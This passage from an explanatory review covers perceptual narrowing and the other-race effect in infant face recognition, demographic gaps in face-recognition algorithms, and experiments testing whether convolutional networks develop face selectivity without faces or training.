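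The result held up with another species of macaque. In *Plasticity of Face Processing in Infancy* (Pascalis, Scott and colleagues, 2005), 18 six-month-olds spent 56.2% of their looking time on the new monkey, while 13 nine-month-olds spent 49.8%, which is no better than chance.

Kelly, Quinn and colleagues (2007), in *The Other-Race Effect Develops During Infancy*, asked whether narrowing also happens among human faces. They tested 192 White infants in Sheffield, with 16 infants for each combination of age and face group. After habituating to one face, each infant saw it beside a new one from the same group. The researchers switched between full-face and three-quarter views before the test, so an infant couldn't succeed by matching two identical pictures. The table shows the percentage of looking time spent on the new face, with an asterisk marking scores significantly above 50%.

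| Faces shown | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 63.7* | 58.3* | 59.7* |
| African | 60.9* | 55.4 | 51.3 |
| Middle Eastern | 57.3* | 56.7 | 53.5 |
| Chinese | 58.7* | 56.4* | 48.2 |

Infants are usually said to tell apart faces from four groups at three months, two at six months and one at nine. *A Mechanistic Approach to Cross-Domain Perceptual Narrowing* takes the six-month result as a sign that narrowing spares faces similar to the familiar ones for longer, since infants that age still passed the test with Chinese faces. The table gives little support for this, because six-month-olds scored slightly higher with Middle Eastern faces than with Chinese ones. Only the Chinese score was significant, because scores varied less among the infants who saw Chinese faces. The nine-month scores are clearer, since the four face groups differed significantly only at that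 age, but 16 infants are too few to show that an ability is gone. If nine-month-olds' true average for Middle Eastern faces were the 53.5% in the table, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time.

In a second experiment in 2009, Kelly's group tested Chinese infants and found the reverse, with nine-month-olds recognizing only Chinese faces. This makes the overall pattern more believable because it means White faces are not simply easier to tell apart.

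### Whose faces infants see

Recordings from head-mounted cameras show that infants' experience of faces is lopsided. Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, analysed more than 72,000 images from 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months. Faces were in view for about 15 minutes of every waking hour for the youngest infants and 5 minutes for the oldest. The faces belonged to only a few people and were mostly close and large, with both eyes visible. Carnevali and colleagues cite a similar figure for three-month-olds, who have faces in view 21% of the time, most often the main caregiver's.

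*Face Processing in Infancy and Beyond* (Quinn, Lee and Pascalis, 2019) collects figures on the race and sex of the faces infants see. In head-camera recordings from Toronto, 96% of the faces infants saw in their first three months were of their own race, and 70% were female. Parents in Las Vegas reported 92% own-race and 71% female faces. In Hangzhou, where more than 99% of the population belongs to one racial group, parents reported 64% female faces. *An adult face bias in infants that is modulated by face race* reports that adults account for 77% to 81% of first-year interactions.

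The camera figures imply that an infant sees other-race faces for roughly 36 seconds per waking hour (4% of 15 minutes). The total falls as the infant gets older, and the faces may belong to only one or two people.

A camera records what is in front of the infant, which can differ from what the infant looks at. *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science* reports that, in play sessions recorded with wearable eye trackers, only 2% to 12% of visual attention went to faces. Many of the home recordings that researchers use, including some used to train neural networks, are also cross-sectional. They compare different infants at each age, so they can't show how one infant's surroundings change. *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* notes that the evidence for a decline in faces between 1 and 24 months comes from studies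 of this kind.

### Narrowing as a side effect of learning

Such skewed experience could produce narrowing if infants learn to describe faces efficiently. Kelly's and Pascalis's groups both use the idea of a "face space", which the psychologist Tim Valentine proposed in 1991. Each face is a point in this space, positioned by how it differs from the average of all the faces a person has seen. Each direction in the space is a way faces can differ. A brain with limited capacity does best to devote that capacity to the differences that occur often.

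Suppose faces differ in only two measurements, A and B, and a learner can store only one number per face. Among familiar faces, A has a variance of 9 and B has a variance of 1. Among unfamiliar faces, these variances are reversed. Both groups have the same average face. A learner that hasn't specialised stores an equal mix of A and B, which keeps half of the variance in each group.

Now suppose 95% of the faces the learner sees are familiar ones. Across all faces, A has a variance of 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 1 = 8.6, and B has a variance of 1.4, so the learner loses the least variance by storing only A. It then keeps 90% of the variance among familiar faces, up from 50%, and 10% of the variance among unfamiliar ones, down from 50%. Its accuracy rises on familiar faces and falls on unfamiliar ones, although it has only become better at describing the faces it sees.

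The loss depends on the capacity limit, because a learner that could store both numbers would lose nothing. In this example, A remains the better choice until unfamiliar faces make up half of the faces the learner sees.

The data from Sheffield match only half of this prediction. Scores fell for the three unfamiliar groups, but they didn't rise for White faces, where they went from 63.7% at three months to 59.7% at nine. Older infants did need less time to learn a face. Three-month-olds looked for 71 seconds on average before losing interest, and nine-month-olds for 39. Infants may have become more efficient at learning White faces without scoring higher. But nine-month-olds also spent less time looking at the unfamiliar faces, which gave them less chance to learn those faces and could explain part of the decline.

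### Do infants start out good at every kind of face?

According to a rival account, which its supporters call perceptual learning, young infants are poor at telling any faces apart. On this account, they improve first with familiar faces and later, less fully, with others, without losing any ability.

Chien, Wang and Huang (2016), in *Developing the Own-Race Advantage in 4-, 6-, and 9-Month-Old Taiwanese Infants*, tested this with photographs of Taiwanese, White and Filipino women. They cropped the photographs to an oval that hid the hair and ears. The 51 infants saw one face for 20 seconds, then saw it beside a picture of a different woman, the same woman with new eyes, or the same woman with her eyes set wider apart.

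- Four-month-olds noticed only a change from one Taiwanese woman to another.
- Six-month-olds also noticed a change of White woman, and new eyes on a Taiwanese face.
- Nine-month-olds noticed a change of woman in all three groups, but noticed new eyes only on Taiwanese faces.

No age group noticed the wider spacing. Performance with unfamiliar faces improved between four and nine months, the opposite of what Kelly's group found.

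The evidence for this exact sequence is thin. Chien and colleagues ran 27 separate tests of looking preference, and the eight that reached significance had p-values between 0.012 and 0.045. Their overall analysis showed an effect of the type of change, but no effect of age or face group and no interaction between them. The sequence may partly reflect which tests happened to reach significance.

The two accounts differ most over unfamiliar faces at three or four months, and again at nine months. *The development of the own-race advantage in school-age children* points out that results at the younger age depend on the method. Experiments with cropped faces tend to find an early advantage for the infant's own group, whereas experiments with whole heads find none. Young infants look more than older ones at the outer parts of a face, such as the hairline, so Kelly's three-month-olds may have recognized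 people by their hair. Everyone in those photographs had dark hair, but a hairstyle still looks much the same after a quarter turn of the head.

In the Taiwanese experiment, the familiar face in the test was the same photograph that the infant had just studied. Nine-month-olds could have passed by remembering the picture, without being able to recognize the woman from another angle. Each experiment's design thus makes its own conclusion more likely, and a fairer test would combine cropped faces with a change of viewpoint.

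The monkey experiments are the best evidence that infants lose an ability. For the 2005 experiment, Pascalis and colleagues cropped the monkey pictures to ovals without ears and used the same photograph for learning and test. Six-month-olds therefore couldn't have passed by using hair, and nine-month-olds failed even though they could have matched the pictures. Chien and colleagues accept narrowing for other species and limit their claim to other races.

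Evidence from infants raised among several racial groups fits the learning account better. *Toward characterization of perceptual specialization for faces in Multiracial contexts* (2024) describes Chinese infants in Kuala Lumpur, where they also see many Malay people and fewer White people. At three to four months, they could tell apart only Chinese women's faces. At eight to nine months, they could also tell apart Malay women's faces but not White women's, so their abilities expanded in the order of their experience with each group. One result from the United States doesn't fit either account well. Three-month-olds with Asian mothers and White fathers could tell White faces apart but not Asian ones, although infants of that age usually see their mothers most.

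Even a clear failure at nine months may not mean that infants can't see the difference. Other researchers found that nine-month-olds could tell apart faces of another race when a cue first drew their attention to the right place. Happy or angry expressions also helped older infants do this. Quinn and colleagues also note that three-month-olds prefer to look at faces of their own race, six-month-olds have no preference, and nine-month-olds prefer faces of another race. A nine-month-old might look equally at two unfamiliar faces because both are interesting, even if it can tell them apart. *Is Visual Perceptual Narrowing an Obligatory Developmental Process?* (2018) cites recent findings that cast doubt on how robust perceptual narrowing is in vision.

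Infants probably become less able to tell monkey faces apart. With human faces of other races, the evidence is better for a growing gap between own-race and other-race faces than for a loss of ability, because in some experiments infants improve with other-race faces but improve more with own-race faces.

### How little it takes to prevent or undo narrowing

If a lack of experience causes the decline, a little experience might prevent it. After their first test, the 18 six-month-olds in the 2005 monkey experiment took home a folder of six macaque portraits, each with a name. Their parents showed them the pictures for a minute or two a day for two weeks, then less often until the infants were nine months old. The infants could then tell apart monkeys they had never seen before, looking at the new face 55.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the nine-month-olds who had received no folder.

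The comparison is imperfect. The researchers used one-tailed tests to compare each group with chance, but did not report a test comparing the two groups directly. The trained infants had also done the task before, and the untrained infants had not spent a similar amount of time looking at pictures with their parents.

Heron-Delaney, Anzures and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Training Prevents the Emergence of the Other Race Effect during Infancy*, used a better control, giving White infants either a picture book of named Asian faces or a similar book of White faces. The infants saw their book daily for a week, every other day for the next week and at least weekly for ten more weeks, about twenty sessions in all. At nine months, infants who had the book of Asian faces could still tell Asian faces apart, but the other group couldn't. In a 2012 experiment, Anzures and colleagues started later,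 with White infants of eight to ten months who already couldn't tell Asian faces apart. After three weeks of daily videos of Asian women introducing themselves, the infants could distinguish Asian faces.

Twenty short sessions hardly change the proportion of unfamiliar faces that an infant sees. In the two-measurement example, the learner wouldn't change what it stored until unfamiliar faces made up half of its experience. If infants learn by compressing their experience, they must give some moments more weight than others.

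Individual names may help infants keep the ability to tell faces apart. In 2009 Lisa Scott and Alexandra Monesson gave infants books in which each monkey had its own name, every monkey was labelled "monkey", or the monkeys had no labels. Only the infants who heard individual names could still tell monkeys apart at nine months. Reynolds and Roth connect training with individually named monkeys to a "learned attention" model, in which infants learn to attend to the features that identify individuals. On this view, narrowing depends on the training signal as well as on the mix of faces infants see. Social contact could matter too. Infants who met a Mandarin speaker in person kept their ability to tell Mandarin sounds apart, but infants who watched a video of the speaker didn't. Videos did help infants tell Asian faces apart, so face learning seems to depend less on a live partner.

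Children adopted into another country go through a much longer version of the same experiment. Korean adults adopted by French families between the ages of three and nine recognized White faces better than Asian ones, just as native French adults did, so their original advantage had reversed. In another study, Asian children adopted at 2 to 26 months and tested at 6 to 14 years recognized Asian and White faces equally well. This is puzzling if earlier experience has stronger effects, because the children who moved youngest should have changed most. However, these children had spent fewer years in their new countries when tested, and the two studies used different tests.

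A 2019 study by Elinor McKone and colleagues found that social contact with people of other races between the ages of 5 and 12 reduced the other-race effect, while contact in adulthood did not. This suggests a sensitive period that lasts well beyond infancy, though intensive laboratory training can still reduce the effect in adults.

Toddlers may need only a few minutes of training to get better at telling other-race faces apart. Sensoy, Krasotkina and colleagues (2024), in *Successful sensitization of 2.5-year-olds to other-race faces through bimodal training*, blended photographs of two Asian women into a series of 21 steps. They showed 21 White children 212 pictures from this series for three-quarters of a second each, less than three minutes in all. Blends that were three-quarters one woman and one-quarter the other appeared most often, so the pictures formed two clusters. These were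 meant to teach the children that there were two people.

The researchers briefly showed the children one woman, then either the same woman or the other. Before training, the children looked equally long in both cases. Afterwards, they looked for 5.1 seconds when the woman was the same and 3.3 seconds when she was different (p = 0.008). Infants usually prefer novelty, but the researchers had predicted this preference for the repeated face from an earlier experiment with 12-month-olds. Fourteen other children, who had received no training, showed the same preference with White faces.

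The children saw the same two women in training and testing, so the experiment doesn't show that they became better at telling Asian faces apart in general. It also had no group that saw a different mixture of the same pictures. The earlier experiment with 12-month-olds included such a group, and those infants, who mostly saw the halfway blend, didn't learn to tell the two women apart. Sensoy and colleagues leave open how long the effect lasts.

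### Where exposure doesn't explain enough

Two newer sets of results make it harder to explain the other-race effect simply by how many faces of each race infants have seen. *Enhanced Prototype Formation for Other-Race Faces in Infancy* (Guan, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether infants average faces together. The researchers blended one hidden face with each of twelve others to make a "family" of twelve faces, and showed infants each blend for three seconds. The infants then saw the hidden face beside a new one. If they had formed an average of the family, the hidden face would seem familiar and they would look more at the new one.

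Infants preferred the new face only when the faces came from an unfamiliar group. In Canada, 42 White infants spent 57% of their looking time on the new face when the faces were of another race, and 51% when they were White. In China, ten Asian infants spent 59% on the new face with other-race faces and 49% with Asian ones. Guan and colleagues suggest that infants summarize unfamiliar faces as a type but treat familiar ones as individuals, and that this later makes it hard to tell unfamiliar people apart.

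A simpler explanation is that the unfamiliar blends all looked alike, so the infants thought they were seeing one person. To test this, Guan and colleagues showed another 35 infants a single other-race blend twelve times. If infants couldn't tell the blends apart, this should have had the same effect as showing twelve different blends, but the infants looked equally at the hidden face and the new one. The result counts against the simpler explanation. Guan and colleagues conclude that the infants could tell the faces apart, but the result doesn't show this, because infants who saw no difference between the two test faces would also look at them equally.

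Among 28 White Canadian infants tested in early 2022, before pandemic restrictions ended, the extra averaging of other-race faces increased with age (r = 0.38). Among 25 tested in mid-2023, after restrictions ended, it decreased with age (r = −0.44), and the difference between the cohorts was significant (p = 0.003). Infants in the second cohort probably met more varied people, which would support an effect of exposure. But the researchers didn't measure which faces the infants saw, and the cohorts also differed in other ways.

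The results for teenagers are harder to explain by exposure. *How Is Race Perceived During Adolescence?* (Dai, Griffin and Scherf, 2024) combined 16 studies of 1,321 people aged roughly 10 to 22. The advantage for own-race faces was small (Hedges's g = 0.24, or about a quarter of a standard deviation) and did not vary systematically with age. It should grow over those years if it depends on the number of faces a person has seen, since most would be own-race faces, or shrink if meeting more people at school and university reduces it.

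Exposure could still explain the bias if learning levels off early, so that additional faces add almost nothing after childhood. The bias would then stay about the same through adolescence, but its size would have to be settled in childhood, when training and adoption can change it considerably. The meta-analysis also found no systematic effect of the participant's own race. If exposure explained the bias, members of a minority should have a smaller one, because they usually see many majority faces. This evidence is weak because most participants were White teenagers in mostly White countries. Dai and colleagues call for studies that also measure motivation, friendships and ethnic identity, which a count of faces would not capture.

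### Face-recognition networks and unbalanced data

Engineers train face-recognition networks to build something close to a face space. The network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, and training moves the lists for one person closer together and the lists for different people farther apart. The system then treats two photographs as showing the same person if their lists are close enough. If nearly all the training photographs come from one group, training does little to separate individuals in another group, and their lists may end up close together.

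A simulation by the psychologist Benjamin Balas, which Chien and colleagues describe, shows how an other-race effect could develop without any loss of ability, as the perceptual learning account says it does in infants. Balas trained a statistical model of face recognition on 16, 32 or 64 faces, 90% of them from one racial group. Recognition improved for both groups as the number of faces grew, but it improved more for the majority group. Training on the majority group alone gave similar results.

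Face recognition algorithms from companies and universities have shown a comparable effect. In 2011 Jonathon Phillips and colleagues compared algorithms submitted to a 2006 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A combination of algorithms from Western countries was more accurate with White faces, and a combination of algorithms from East Asia was more accurate with East Asian faces.

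NIST's 2019 report on demographic effects, by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million photographs. The main gap was in false matches, in which an algorithm mistakes two different people for the same person. When algorithms compared pairs of photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. The rates were lowest for Eastern Europeans, and high for East Asians and for West and East Africans. Several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asians, which suggests that the developers' training data mattered, but NIST couldn't test this because it didn't know what those data were. Face recognition has become more accurate since 2019, and the gaps may be different now.

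Networks, like infants, do best with the kinds of faces they have seen most, and more varied examples can reduce the gap. Their errors are less similar to people's. Meissner and Brigham found that with other-race faces, people more often fail to recognize faces they have seen and more often accept faces they haven't. In the algorithms NIST tested, false match rates varied much more between demographic groups than missed match rates, which often differed by less than a factor of three. This may be partly because people in such experiments have to remember faces, while an algorithm compares two photographs directly.

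Infants seem to lose the ability to tell monkeys apart, but a network's accuracy with a rare group of faces usually rises during training, only more slowly than for the majority. A network that starts from random connections is poor with all faces, so to lose an ability it would normally have to train on varied faces first and a narrower set later. Networks also need far more individuals to learn from, typically many thousands of labelled people, whereas six named monkeys were enough to preserve an infant's ability to tell new monkeys apart.

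Sex differences make the analogy even less convincing. Infants see mostly women, and in some experiments their early advantage with own-race faces appears only for female faces. The algorithms NIST tested made more false matches with women than with men.

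## Can neural networks learn face perception without a built-in face prior?

Researchers can't keep a human infant from seeing faces, and the monkeys they raised without seeing faces also grew up without face-to-face contact. With a neural network, researchers choose all the training images, so they can remove the faces or skip training altogether. Standard image networks have no parts designed specifically for faces. If one develops human-like face perception, that ability doesn't require a built-in face prior, although infants could still have one.

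Many of the experiments use AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that neuroscientists often treat as a rough model of the visual cortex. It has five convolutional layers, followed by three layers that use their output to choose a category. Each convolutional layer applies a set of filters, which are small grids of connection strengths, at every position of the layer below. A unit is one filter applied at one position, and a channel is all the units that share a filter. The last convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 units, or 43,264 units in total.

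### Face units without any training

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, filled AlexNet's filters with random numbers and recorded how the units responded to pictures. They used 200 greyscale images each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each other category (p < 0.001 for every comparison). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units in the last convolutional layer, or about 0.6%, met this criterion. Chance explains few of them, since if faces and hands drew equal responses on average, about 22 of the layer's 43,264 units would pass the comparison with hands, and fewer would pass every comparison.

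To measure how strongly a unit prefers faces, Baek and colleagues divided the difference between its average responses to faces and non-faces by the typical spread of its responses within each group:

FSI = (R̄_face − R̄_nonface) / √((σ²_face + σ²_nonface) / 2)

A value of zero means no preference. The random units' average was close to that of face neurons recorded in monkeys. The units also responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones, and they still appeared when the random connections were much weaker or somewhat stronger than usual.

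The face units probably arise because stacking random filters produces many arbitrary preferences for fairly complex patterns, some of which happen to suit faces. The first two layers contained almost no face units. Pictures of faces also resemble one another more than pictures of most things do, so a unit that responds to one face tends to respond to others. Baek and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and found that 39 categories had selective units of their own, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. In the random network they examined most closely, 465 units preferred faces and 772 preferred horns.

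To test whether the random units could support face detection, they then trained a support vector machine, a program that learns from labelled examples to separate two classes, on the units' responses and tested it on new pictures. It did about as well with the 465 face units as with the whole layer, and much worse with the same number of unselective units. Units selective for other categories also worked well, so detection didn't depend on the face units.

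This falls short of face detection without learning. The researchers needed labelled faces to find the face units, and the program learned from labelled faces which responses to count. A newborn whose brain contained such neurons by chance would still need some way to connect them, rather than the horn neurons, to the muscles that turn its eyes. Random wiring would also differ between infants, so genes or early learning would have to explain why newborns share a preference.

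### Are they really face units?

A unit can pass Baek's test without responding to the shape of a face, because any consistent difference between the sets of pictures is enough, such as a smooth round outline or dark patches at a certain height. Baek and colleagues tried to rule this out with scrambled faces and with blurry images that keep a face's texture but lose its form, and the units responded less to both. These controls count against a preference for local texture, but a scrambled face also loses its outline, so the units could still be responding to that.

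Two studies from 2026 tested whether such preferences carry over to other pictures. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, looked for face units in an untrained ResNet-50, a newer and deeper convolutional network. Some units preferred faces in one set of images, but the preference disappeared in two other sets. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested 20 random networks of four designs, including AlexNet. They required each unit's preference to reach a t statistic of 7, about twice as strict as Baek's threshold, and to hold in an independent set of images. No network passed. With a threshold of 3, some face units appeared, but their preference didn't reliably carry over.

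Baek and colleagues had also tested their units on new pictures, with better results, but their additional sets contained only faces. The 2026 studies replaced both the faces and the comparison categories. That is a harder test, because a unit that prefers light ovals to one set of chairs and horns may have no preference when the comparison objects change. The 2026 results make it unlikely that random networks contain general face detectors. The networks instead contain scattered, weak preferences that depend on the comparison.

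Some of the same doubts apply to real neurons. *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (2024) summarizes several studies concluding that monkeys' face neurons respond to visual features that tend to accompany faces, not to faces as such. In one, the neurons kept responding after scrambling destroyed the face. In another, a model fitted only to the neurons' responses to other objects predicted their responses to faces. Newborns' preference for faces is also imprecise, so a random network might be a reasonable model of it, but only if its units preferred the patterns newborns prefer, such as dark blobs on a light head rather than light blobs on a dark one.

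### Networks trained on everything but faces

Xu and colleagues found face-selective units in a network trained without faces. They started with ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and used an automatic face detector, then two people, to find and remove pictures with human or primate faces, including cartoons and face-like objects. They also dropped categories that had lost too many pictures, which left 662,619 photographs in 736 categories. AlexNet learned to name these categories about as well as it normally does.

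To test the network on faces, Xu and colleagues replaced its final layers with a new classifier and trained that on labelled pictures. In a task with 204 object categories and one face category, the deprived network recognized 86.5% of faces as faces, compared with 93.9% for a normal AlexNet. In a task of identifying 133 people, the deprived network was right 69.3% of the time and the normal one 65.9%, where guessing would give 0.75%. Xu and colleagues attribute the deprived network's worse detection and slightly better identification to how the two networks arrange their responses. In the normal network, faces form a tight group far from other objects, which makes a face easy to detect but individuals harder to tell apart. In the deprived network, faces are spread out among the objects.

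The deprived network's face module was weaker, however. It had two face-selective channels among the 256 in the last convolutional layer, compared with four in the normal network. On average, these channels responded 1.29 times as strongly to faces as to the next best category in the deprived network, and 3.63 times as strongly in the normal network. Five more deprived networks, trained from different random starts, each had one or two weakly face-selective channels.

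Baek and colleagues also trained their random networks, with a similar result. Face selectivity fell after training on 500 categories without recognizable faces, and after training on all of ImageNet, which contains many faces but has no category for them. It rose only when the researchers added a face category, using pictures from their own study. Training on images that contained faces therefore wasn't enough to preserve the random networks' selectivity, because the training signal didn't reward grouping faces together.

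The claim that the network in Xu's experiment learned "without faces" needs two qualifications. First, the classifier that identified the 133 people had learned from 250 photographs of each, or 33,250 pictures of faces. The experiment shows that features learned from objects are good enough for telling faces apart, given labelled examples. Second, the screening covered only human and primate faces. Dogs, cats and birds remained, and ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a network that has learned to separate those breeds has learned from many images of two eyes above a nose and a mouth.

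### Illusory faces and upside-down faces

Turning a face upside down impairs recognition more than turning other objects upside down. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe this face inversion effect as a marker of face-specific processing, so researchers use it to test whether a network processes faces as people do. Another test is pareidolia, which is seeing a face in an object such as an electrical socket or the front of a car.

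Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, ran two tests on five networks trained to recognize objects. They froze everything except the last layer, which they trained to separate about 13,000 pictures of faces from a similar number of objects. They then tested the networks on 300 photographs of objects that look like faces. The networks assigned these pictures an average probability of being a face of 13% to 20%, depending on the network, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary objects. The networks were also 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to classify a face correctly when it was upside down, whereas turning objects upside down didn't hurt performance.

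Zhao and colleagues considered these networks new to human faces because ImageNet's curators had blurred the faces in its photographs in 2021. That is doubtful, since the pretrained networks came from the same software library that Xu and colleagues had used for their example of a network with face experience. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in their next experiment by training the same five designs from scratch on Caltech-256, a smaller collection of object photographs, first with all the people removed and then with the animals removed as well.

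The inversion effect persisted in all but one design. Including animals made it stronger by 1.5 points on average, so practice with animal faces helps a little but isn't the main source of the effect. The response to illusory faces was less consistent. Without animals, it was significant in only three of the five designs, and these networks gave ordinary objects a 24% to 41% chance of being faces, so their responses aren't good evidence of human-like pareidolia. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on different combinations of tasks and compared them with people's judgements and brain activity. They found human-like responses to illusory faces in the networks optimized to recognize both faces and objects.

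In a last experiment, Zhao and colleagues retrained the final layer to identify 1,000 people. The networks pretrained on ImageNet were right 34% of the time on average, and those pretrained on Caltech-256 were right 20% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

The inversion effect in these networks may come from the training of their last layer, which had just learned from thousands of ordinary photographs of faces, most of them presumably upright. The test was also easier than the one psychologists use, because the networks only had to detect faces, not recognize individuals.

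### Networks trained to recognize people

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained networks to recognize both objects and individual people. The networks developed separate parts for the two tasks. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early stages used general visual machinery and the final stages relied on parts dedicated to faces, as in the brain. "We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," said Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers. She concluded that the brain has a separate system for faces because that is what an optimized solution looks like.

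In *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested networks for several characteristics of human face perception, including the inversion effect and the other-race effect. Networks trained to recognize individuals showed all of them, but networks trained on objects showed none, even when the researchers also trained them to detect faces and matched the amount of face experience. Detecting a face apparently doesn't require the same features as identifying whose it is.

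The inversion effect isn't specific to faces either. A network trained to tell cars apart did worse with upside-down cars, and one trained on upside-down faces did worse with upright ones. The effect seems to arise in any system that has learned to make fine distinctions within a category it saw in one orientation. Using the effect to test whether a system is human-like therefore shows what the system learned to do, but gives little evidence of whether it has a face module of the kind evolution might have built.

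In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) measured how the advantage for upright over upside-down faces grows with training. They trained 1,224 networks on photographs of White adults, varying the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of pictures of each from 1 to 300. Each network then judged whether two new photographs showed the same person. The score was the probability that the network rated a random pair showing the same person as more similar than a random pair showing different people, so guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained on hundreds of pictures scored 0.018 higher on upright faces than on upside-down ones. The gap was 0.089 after thousands of pictures and 0.18 after tens of thousands. Nearly all of the growth came from improvement on upright faces, as it does in children.

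The performance gap between White and Asian faces also grew with the number of training pictures, from 0.016 in networks trained on fewer than ten to 0.175 in those trained on tens of thousands. Performance on Asian faces improved too, but more slowly. This matches the perceptual learning account of the other-race effect in infants.

The "experience alone" in the title includes training with labels as well as seeing faces. Each picture came with a label identifying the person, and the network adjusted its connections to get the label right. Dobs's comparison suggests that the same pictures with a different task would not have produced the effect. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that infants don't learn from labelled still photographs. Among the networks trained on 10,000 pictures, the number of people shown (50 or 1,000) made no consistent difference, but even 50 is many more people than an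 infant usually sees.

The studies seem to disagree about which networks have an inversion effect, partly because they measured different things.

| Study | Experience with faces | What the researchers measured | Advantage for upright faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | None, no training at all | Strength of face units' responses | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | None, trained on other photographs | Strength of face channels' responses | Not found |
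| Zhao and colleagues | Last layer only | Telling faces from objects | 5 to 8 points |
| Dobs and colleagues, 2023 | Objects, with or without face detection | Performance with faces | No |
| Dobs and colleagues, 2023 | Recognizing individuals | Performance with faces | Yes |
| Guy and colleagues | Recognizing 2 to 1,000 people | Matching photographs of one person | Grows with training |

A weaker response to an upside-down face doesn't mean that a network recognizes it less well. The results for recognizing individuals come closest to the human effect, and they all suggest that training on that task is the cause.

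The inversion effect is a weakness in robustness that people and networks share. Upside-down faces are out of distribution for a system that has learned from upright ones, and getting better at recognizing upright faces didn't help Guy's networks recognize upside-down ones.

### Do trained face units work like the brain's?

Face units can form without labels. Janini and Cichy studied eight networks trained on ImageNet without category names, using self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to describe a picture in much the same way after simple changes such as new cropping or colours. In the final layer of these networks, 3.6% of units preferred faces in all the image sets. Across 40 kinds of picture, the average responses of these units had a correlation of 0.73 with those of the fusiform face area, the main face region in people. Both preferred curved objects to angular ones, for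 example. Without the pictures of faces, the correlation was 0.59, so the units also share some of the region's weaker preferences.

Dipani and Ratan Murty reached a less favourable conclusion by comparing responses to 515 individual photographs. Responses in different people's face areas had a median correlation of 0.98 after correcting for noise. The best of 36 trained networks fell short of that by 0.32. Removing a network's category-selective units didn't make it worse at predicting brain activity, because the useful information was spread widely among the other units.

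The two studies are compatible because averaging over many pictures of one kind hides how differently networks and brains respond to individual pictures. Current networks learn to prefer faces without a face prior, but their responses to individual pictures still differ noticeably from those of the human face region.

### Why did the monkeys do worse?

Monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop normal face patches, whereas Xu's face-deprived network developed weak face channels and could support good recognition. Part of the difference comes from what researchers can measure. A brain scan detects a face patch only if many face-selective neurons lie close together, and Arcaro and colleagues also required the patch to appear in the same place on different days. In a network, researchers can inspect every channel, and the channels have no physical arrangement in which patches could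 form. Two channels with a 1.29-fold preference might well escape a scanner if they were scattered through a monkey's cortex. By this reasoning, both the monkeys and the network ended up with reduced face selectivity, and the scans made the monkeys' loss look more complete.

This can't explain the recordings from single neurons. Even after the deprived monkeys had lived among other monkeys for years, Sharma and Livingstone couldn't use recordings from the animals' neurons to identify an individual across changes of expression. A classifier using the responses of Xu's deprived network could identify 133 people in new photographs. Some of that difference could come from measurement, because the classifier had access to the whole layer and 250 labelled pictures of each person, while the experimenters could record only a small sample of neurons. But the two systems also had very different experience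 before they were tested on faces.

The network was trained on hundreds of thousands of photographs in 736 categories, including many animals with faces, whereas the monkeys had seen little beyond one room. Features that separate so many categories are likely to include some that also separate people. Zhao's results suggest that this variety matters, because the networks trained on ImageNet identified faces considerably better than those trained on the smaller Caltech-256. The training signal also differed, since a network that must tell beagles from basset hounds has to keep fine details that a monkey can ignore when reaching for food. Janini and Cichy's results show that category labels aren't essential, but their networks learned from the same varied photographs, many of which contained people.

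A network also doesn't select its own training images. The deprived monkeys preferred to look at hands, which gave them more experience with hands. A fair comparison would require training a network on what a deprived monkey actually saw, including the extra views of hands.

### What is left when there is no face prior

Xu and colleagues argue that face-specific processing in neural networks must come from general experience, because the networks have no inherited mechanisms or biases for faces. They are right about faces, but the networks still have strong biases of other kinds.

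Convolution is one inductive bias built into these networks. The 43,264 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer share 256 filters, so whatever a filter learns about a nose in one place also applies in 168 others. Brains have no known way of copying connections like this, and Baek and colleagues call convolution biologically implausible. Pooling, another standard operation, keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood, which hides small shifts in position. The face units in Baek's randomly initialized network tolerated changes in a face's position, size and angle before any learning, so this tolerance must have come from the architecture. In infants, evolution or experience has to provide the ability to recognize a face that has moved to another part of the visual field.

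The training objective is also a bias. Dobs's networks became human-like only when trained to recognize individuals, a task the researchers chose. Self-supervised learning removes the labels, but researchers still decide which changes to an image the network should ignore, which assumes something about what stays the same. Infants may have a similar bias, since hearing individual names helped them keep telling monkeys apart.

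The photographs carry a bias too, because people took them. A person photographing a dog usually points the camera at it, holds the camera upright and gets close enough for the dog to fill much of the frame. ImageNet's curators then kept the pictures that matched a category. A network trained on these pictures never has to find anything in a cluttered room or select what to attend to. The photographers and curators have already done this for it, as the newborn's face detector does for the infant in the two-process theory. In Guy's study, the researchers also ran each test picture through a program that finds and aligns the face before giving it to their networks.

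## Is human vision still more robust than machine vision?

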